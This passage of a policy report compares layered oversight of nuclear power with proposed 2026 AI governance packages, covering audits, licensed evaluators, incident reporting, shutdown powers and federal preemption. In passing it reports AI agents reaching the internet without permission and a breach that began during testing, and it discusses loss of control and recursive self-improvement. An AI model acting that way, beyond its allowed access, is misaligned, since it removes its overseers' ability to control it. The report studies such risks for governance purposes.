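| Binding rules | Yes | They can require companies to produce it | No | They authorize penalties that somebody else must impose |
| Incident reporting | No | Yes, often after harm | Only if somebody investigates | No |
| Whistleblowers and covert tests | No | Yes | In part | No |
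| Regulators and courts | Within their legal powers | Yes, by demand | Yes | Yes |
| Insurers | Through the terms of a policy | Mostly what the customer supplies | Yes, when they set a price | They can charge more or refuse cover |

However many audits a company undergoes, somebody else still has to set the limit on risk and be able to stop a release.

In the invented example, two tests with a shared blind spot find the flaw about 79% of the time. If somebody acts on only half of the findings, the public is protected in about 39% of cases. Adding the different source of evidence raises that to 47%, while keeping the same two tests but acting on 90% of findings raises it to 71%. When companies can ignore bad results, a regulator with the power to make them act may protect the public more than better detection would.

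### The layers in nuclear power

American nuclear power has combined public and private oversight for more than forty years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses plants, sets binding rules and keeps inspectors on site. In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private nonprofit that inspects its members' plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry owns, insures the utilities against damage to their own plants.

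*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives the best short description of how these layers fit together. It describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and the commission wanted a similar body for offshore drilling. INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20, a third of them permanent inspectors and the rest on loan from the industry. An inspection took five to six weeks, including two at the plant. INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president met the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every grade. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 triggered a shutdown.

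The insurer could see the grades and charged the best sites lower premiums. It also required its customers to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever tried the second option. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire people who understood the plants as well as the operators did. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) reports that INPO now has 300 staff, plus about 60 on loan. That is a large staff for an industry that had 26 operators when the commission wrote, and many times the size of METR's in January 2026.

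INPO gained this influence over time. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and senior executives responded by giving it more authority, according to an industry presentation at CSIS, a think tank. Its reputation dates largely from its dispute with Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the company's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but did not get a satisfactory response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company proposed a restart plan, a panel INPO had convened criticized it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

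### Why the private layer worked

*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) emphasizes that after Three Mile Island, utilities believed another accident anywhere could close every plant in the country. One chief executive told his peers that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Government agencies also regulated the plants' revenues, so a utility could not earn enormous profits by taking risks. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gives more weight to how the institute works, including the involvement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on safety, numerical grades, and independence from both its members and the regulator.

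Taylor and Wolak report that American reactors produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. But regulation, insurance and the operators' own experience changed over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. Davis-Besse had all three layers, and they failed to prevent the corrosion there.

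Peach Bottom suggests that INPO could not have worked alone, since years of complaints had less effect than one order from the NRC. The oil spill commission called industry self-policing a supplement to government regulation and gave two examples of what happens without that regulation. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The SEC's chairman ended the program four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed." Electric utilities also persuaded the government to rely on their voluntary plan for storing coal ash, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

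These failures were selected, so they don't prove that self-regulation always needs the state. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines nuclear power and aviation and finds that voluntary initiatives can be useful for safety, but both industries have strong regulators. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that the constant threat of government intervention can make private regulation more effective. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI and might be expected to favor private solutions, also concludes that insurers won't do much to reduce catastrophic AI risk unless the government steps in. One reason is that insurance can make a company less careful, because somebody else will pay for the damage, so an insurer improves safety only if its inspections and conditions more than make up for that.

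INPO would also be a poor source of public assurance on its own, because it keeps its grades secret. It meets with the NRC four times a year and tells the agency about serious problems at particular plants, so the public has to trust the NRC to respond.

AI developers resemble nuclear utilities in that there are few of them and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But AI developers stand to gain far more from taking risks, and they compete over secrets that an INPO inspector on loan from a rival would see. They also need no license to operate, and no insurer requires them to join a safety body to get coverage. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably need a law behind it from the start. Effective programs must also be able to punish members that break the rules, and Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* warns that such punishments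 may violate antitrust law. A law could help with that obstacle too.

### What layers cost

The most obvious drawback of more layers is duplicated work. Engineers who answer the same questions for an evaluator, an auditor, two states and an insurer have less time to fix the problems those people find. Because there are so few qualified assessors, a third audit of Anthropic might mean xAI gets none. In the nuclear industry, INPO coordinates its visits with the NRC to avoid clashes, and AI assessors could share a single set of documents. But five assessors who rely on the same documents will all miss whatever the company left out.

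Responsibility can also be shared so widely that nobody takes it. Halliburton's cement for the Deepwater Horizon's well repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. Its managers still let their own crew and those of BP and Transocean go ahead with the job, apparently without first making sure that the cement would be stable. In the invented example, suppose that two independent testers each become careless because they know about the other, and miss 55% of flaws instead of 30%. Together they miss about 30%, the same as one careful tester working alone. Naming one person who must approve each release, and who can't use somebody else's review as an excuse, would reduce this problem.

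Having several public agencies doesn't guarantee that one will act. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve, two other federal agencies and the states all supervised American commercial banks. Taylor and Wolak note that few people dispute that supervisors failed to enforce existing rules in several important cases.

False confidence may be the most serious drawback. Someone who assumed that the three tests in the example were independent would expect them to miss one dangerous flaw in 37, but they would miss one in five. In a real case, the chemical industry began a safety program called Responsible Care after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. Before the program, an accident at one company hurt the share prices of similar companies, and afterward this effect became much smaller. But Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* summarizes research by Andrew King, which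 found that members had not improved their performance, so investors had apparently become calmer without good reason.

Confidence in one layer can also lead officials to weaken another. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has justified plans for fewer plant inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Yet only one of nine companies in a federal program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. If the others build plants without joining, they could get less oversight from both the NRC and INPO. Legislators who cite voluntary AI audits as a reason to postpone regulation could create the same gap, because the companies that decline an audit are often the ones that most need a regulator.

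Finally, every layer has fixed costs, which small companies find harder to bear. After the oil spill, Congress considered raising the limit on what drilling companies could owe for damage. The effort stalled when members learned that small operators feared they couldn't afford the higher insurance premiums. Their concern was real, but keeping the limit left other people to bear the risk.

INPO avoids part of this problem by charging utilities by the number of reactors they own. Its 2010 budget of $99 million was a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. AI developers could pay for oversight in proportion to their spending on computing power. That would be fairer, but a small company with a dangerous model would still need a thorough examination, and it would have fewer staff to help the examiners.

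## Which whole packages have been proposed, and what does each leave out?

American nuclear power acquired its layers over many years, partly in response to accidents. During 2026, several groups tried to design a whole set of layers for AI at once. The four main packages are a White House accord, a proposal from Anthropic, a bipartisan U.S. House bill and a California state government report. The accord is already in effect but voluntary, while the other three would need new laws.

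### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. It calls for internal controls at each company, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee, but no law requires companies to follow it.

The administration's main argument for voluntary measures is that regulation would slow American companies. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. In March the White House had already asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A voluntary accord can also be adopted quickly. Six companies accepted this one in a single day, while the federal bills on frontier AI were still in committee.

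OpenAI said its November agreements with four outside assessors honored the accord, but the agreements gave most of them much less access than Sam Altman had promised. If those agreements satisfy the accord, a company could apparently comply by hiring an evaluator of its choice to answer a narrow question. The White House later demanded immediate incident reports but named no penalty for failing to provide them.

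Governor Gavin Newsom said in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) that Trump was "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies. This is slightly unfair because the accord calls for an outside auditor, but the companies choose the auditor and decide what to do about the findings.

### Anthropic's proposal

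In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, including those in California, New York and Illinois. He changed his position mainly because Claude Mythos Preview convinced him that frontier models pose serious cybersecurity risks, and he thought biological risks might soon follow.

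Amodei compares frontier models to airliners, which need technical approval before they can carry passengers. His proposal has five parts:

- A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.
- The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that presented unacceptable risks in those areas, with protections against political favoritism.
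- Either a government agency or private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects would do the testing.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights and regularly test their own security.
- Developers would have to report safety incidents in the four areas promptly.

He also says that the government should be able to reverse a release. The essay accompanied a legislative proposal, and Anthropic later pitched a discussion draft to lawmakers. According to the Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, the draft defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures. Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes such a clear threshold because it leaves officials less room to punish companies they dislike. But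 the figures only define how much harm counts as catastrophic. An examiner deciding whether to block a model also needs to know how likely the harm must be, and the word "unacceptable" doesn't specify a probability.

Amodei doesn't say in the essay how long a review may take, or whether a developer may release its model if the examiner runs out of time. This is surprising, because he complains elsewhere in the essay that drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory system. He also doesn't mention whistleblowers. And although automated research happens mostly inside a company, the main power his proposal gives the government is over deployment.

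His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, focused more on what companies could do without waiting for Congress. It called for embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the embedded evaluators. That pledge could start at once but depended on Anthropic's goodwill, whereas the June proposal would bind every company above the threshold but needed legislation. The call for coordination addresses the worry about less careful competitors that led Anthropic in February to drop its promise to pause.

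Anthropic's motives for proposing rules for its own industry are probably mixed. It already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, so if qualified testers remained scarce, a newer competitor might wait longer for one. Protections against political favoritism would also help Anthropic, which the Pentagon labeled a supply-chain risk in February. However, the proposal would let the government block Anthropic's own models too, which a purely selfish company would be unlikely to request. Testing also costs little compared with training a frontier model. Legislators could reduce the practical problem of scarce testers by giving every developer equal access to them.

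### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, is the most detailed of the four packages. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
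| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained a model, or begun to, with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
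| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed IVO to assess continuously whether its safety measures are adequate |

The revenue threshold for large developers is much lower than the $500 million a year in the state laws. But a developer must pass both tests to count as large, so a company that spent billions of dollars on research and sold almost nothing would have only the lightest duties. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law if researchers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

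As in Illinois, an auditor would check each year whether a company had followed its own framework, but the framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements. A company that had committed in its framework to 100 hours of attacks on its filters could therefore cut this to ten hours only if the federal rules allowed it.

The licensed IVO would have the harder job of deciding whether the company's safety measures were good enough. The bill defines the acceptable level as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year in benefits and might cause a disaster that does $1 trillion in damage. On a simple comparison of averages, it would pass if the yearly chance of disaster were below 2%. An IVO that estimated the chance at 0.1% would approve the safeguards and one that estimated it at 5% would reject them, though neither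 could measure it with any confidence. Many people would also object to a 1% yearly chance of such a disaster, especially if they gained little from the model. Still, the bill sets a general standard for what counts as safe enough, which none of the three state laws does.

The procedure would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the IVO would have a week to say whether that was enough. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the findings, much as researchers in Gujarat repeated the pollution auditors' measurements. An IVO would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the company had ignored its warning about the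 problem.

But the company would still choose its IVO. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for deaths or serious injuries caused by its willful misconduct, so an IVO that was merely careless could lose its license but would not owe them damages. This protection may encourage organizations to enter the field, but it seems broader than necessary. The duty to hire an IVO would begin only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on clients. The bill sets no deadline for that first license, so an administration that disliked the system could delay it by licensing nobody.

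The bill is weakest when an IVO finds a serious problem that doesn't threaten immediate disaster. The company must respond to the IVO's recommendations, but the bill itself doesn't clearly require it to carry them out. Regulations could make some corrections mandatory. Without such regulations, a company might respond to every recommendation on time and keep selling a model that its IVO considered inadequately protected.

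Fines can reach $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. In the earlier example of a company that gained $38 million by skipping tests and releasing a model a week early, seven days of fines would come to at most $7 million. A violation that lasted for months could cost far more. The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who choose to receive companies' reports, could also ask a court to order a company to comply.

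### Incidents and emergencies under the bill

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Critical safety incidents include loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but the term would probably have covered the breach of Hugging Face, and perhaps the earlier occasion in May when OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission. Developers wouldn't have to report near misses.

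A competing bill, Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful systems. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

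Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on fresh evidence. Anyone who deliberately disobeyed an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

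The bill would also stop federal officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised measures like the June export controls on Anthropic's models, though officials might still use them if they gave a different reason. The Commerce Department would have to publish its final orders, so outsiders could see more of its reasoning than they could in June.

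However, until the department issued a final order, a company could challenge the first one in court only on constitutional grounds. It could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. If the order covered everything the company sold, a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could lose about $2.5 billion in 45 days. The Cato Institute argues that the government should have to defend any shutdown before a judge. Letting officials act first makes sense in an emergency, but 45 days is a long time to wait for a judge when a temporary restraining order normally expires after 14 days.

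None of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections protects whistleblowers. Employees could report incidents through its confidential channel, which is open to the public, but the bill offers no remedy if their company fires them for it. Obernolte has proposed separate whistleblower legislation, so he doesn't seem to oppose such protections. But if Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, employees would have to rely on other laws for protection.

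### California's recommendations

Newsom commissioned his report on September 18. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* asked officials to consider four changes to state law:

- placing IVOs inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers;
- having IVOs verify the developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and regular tests of whether it works;
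- adding loss of control to the incidents that companies must report.

The order also moved up the deadline for California's IVO criteria under SB 813, from January 1, 2028, to May 1, 2027. If California meets the new deadline, Illinois developers choosing auditors for 2028 will be able to use California's criteria.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is 85 pages long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). California's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four experts, including Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who helped develop the idea of regulatory markets. Its proposal draws on that idea. The state would set standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests and assess companies throughout training, development and deployment.

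UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that IVOs would give state regulators their unredacted findings. Regulators could then see the kind of confidential evidence that OpenAI may remove from Apollo Research's public reports.

Jefferson Public Radio lists further recommendations. Companies would have 48 hours to report critical safety incidents, instead of the present 15 days. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, whom SB 53 mostly leaves out. A surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service, but it would also make audits more expensive when the state wants more of them. A levy on computing power or revenue would avoid this.

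Developers would also have to show that they could shut down their models. State officials could order a system stopped if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it, a quicker route to a judge than the FRONTIER Act provides. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and the state's emergency office would investigate after each order.

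The most unusual recommendation would let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That disclosure would be useful even without a limit, because outsiders know little about this work. A limit would be much harder to write, because it would have to define recursive self-improvement. Amodei says models already write most of the code at major AI companies, so a broad definition would cover a lot of ordinary programming, while a narrow one might cover nothing if one employee still approved each step.

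The recommendations leave the content of the state's standards to be decided later and cover only catastrophic risks. It is also unclear which companies they would apply to. The governor's office says all AI companies should follow the baseline standards, while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models.

Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that safety advocates support the recommendations. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law." Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's contribution to the debate on independent evaluation but did not endorse the shutdown power in the comments that Jefferson Public Radio quoted. None of the recommendations is law, and state legislators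 could not introduce new bills until they returned on December 7.

### Would federal law replace the state rules?

The FRONTIER Act and the California report could conflict, because the bill would override, or preempt, some state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier version from June, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. The July bill's preemption is narrower but has no end date. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting.

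The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. A state could argue that obligations already in force aren't "new", but the sponsors clearly meant to displace them. California's 48-hour reporting rule and mandatory IVOs would fall within the three areas. Its shutdown power might survive, because the bill's limits on other emergency measures apply only to federal officials. SB 53's ban on punishing whistleblowers and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on general unfair competition and public nuisance laws, might also survive.

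Companies want one national standard because they operate across the country. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill aims, among other things, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is therefore little help in judging the cost of following three rather similar frontier safety laws.

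*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a discussion in which the two sides were closer than the dispute suggests. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, said preemption was not an objective in itself and that companies wanted consistent rules. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, would accept a common national standard if Congress matched the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks and states should handle issues such as fraud and children's safety.

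In February the White House told Utah legislators that Fiefia's frontier AI bill was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. An executive order from December 2025 also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If these federal efforts against state laws succeeded and the accord remained the main federal measure, American developers would have few binding safety rules.

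Trahan has since changed her position on preemption. On November 19 she released a new summary in which the federal rules would be a floor, so states could keep stronger laws but not weaker ones. California could require reports within 48 hours while the federal deadline stayed at 72 hours. Audit rules would be harder to compare, because a state might require more frequent audits but give auditors less access. Somebody would have to decide which rule protected people more. The revised text was not available by the end of November.

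### What could pass?

In September the FRONTIER Act was still awaiting action in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act's three initial Republican sponsors help, but the bill would need many more Republican votes to survive a veto.

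Nat Purser, who directs American policy at AVERI, called the July bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a comment that Capitol Releases reproduced, and asked for further improvements. She particularly liked its auditing provisions and narrower preemption. A federal floor would probably please her side more, but it would remove much of what industry hoped to gain. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting another bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that also includes a federal floor. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in frontier AI rules but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain.

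### The packages compared

The table describes the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors introduced it in July.

| | White House accord | Anthropic's June proposal | FRONTIER Act | California report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Each company's internal controls | No unacceptable risk in four areas | Federal minimum for frameworks; benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | State standards, still to be written |
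| Outside assessment | An auditor or evaluator | Mandatory testing by an agency or authorized private body | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed IVO for very large ones | Licensed IVOs from training through deployment |
| Incident reporting | No binding duty | Prompt reports in the four areas | Within 72 hours | Within 48 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | None in law | Not mentioned in Amodei's essay | None | Extended to contractors and former employees |
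| Enforcement | None in law | Government can block or reverse a release | Daily fines; court orders to comply; emergency orders | Loss of an IVO's license; emergency shutdown |
| Internal deployment | Left to each company | Tests cover automated research, but the main power concerns release | Covered by risk reports, IVO assessments and emergency orders | Covered by continuous assessment and a possible limit on self-improvement |

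The differences matter most when a finding is serious but falls short of an emergency. Suppose a company promises 100 hours of test attacks on its filters, stops after 60 and is about to release the model. Under the accord, an auditor might notice and tell the board. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could be fined for breaking its own framework, and a court could delay the release until the tests were finished. But officials would have to learn about the missing hours in time, and the yearly audit might come months after the release. California's IVOs might find the problem earlier, but the shutdown power is only for emergencies. Anthropic's proposal is the only one that would clearly let the government block a release because the model itself was too dangerous, even without an emergency or a broken promise. A third party would run its own tests, so the proposal wouldn't depend on anyone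 noticing the missing 40 hours.

The FRONTIER Act and the California report cover the period before release more fully. Both would give officials regular evidence about models that a company uses only internally, and both would allow emergency orders against them. Anthropic's proposal would identify some of the same dangers, but perhaps only when the company was ready to sell the model.

None of the four packages clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say they were punished for doing this. California's proposal would protect more people, but the published summaries don't mention adding evaluators to those who may receive a report. An IVO with a legal right to interview staff would still learn less if staff feared for their jobs.
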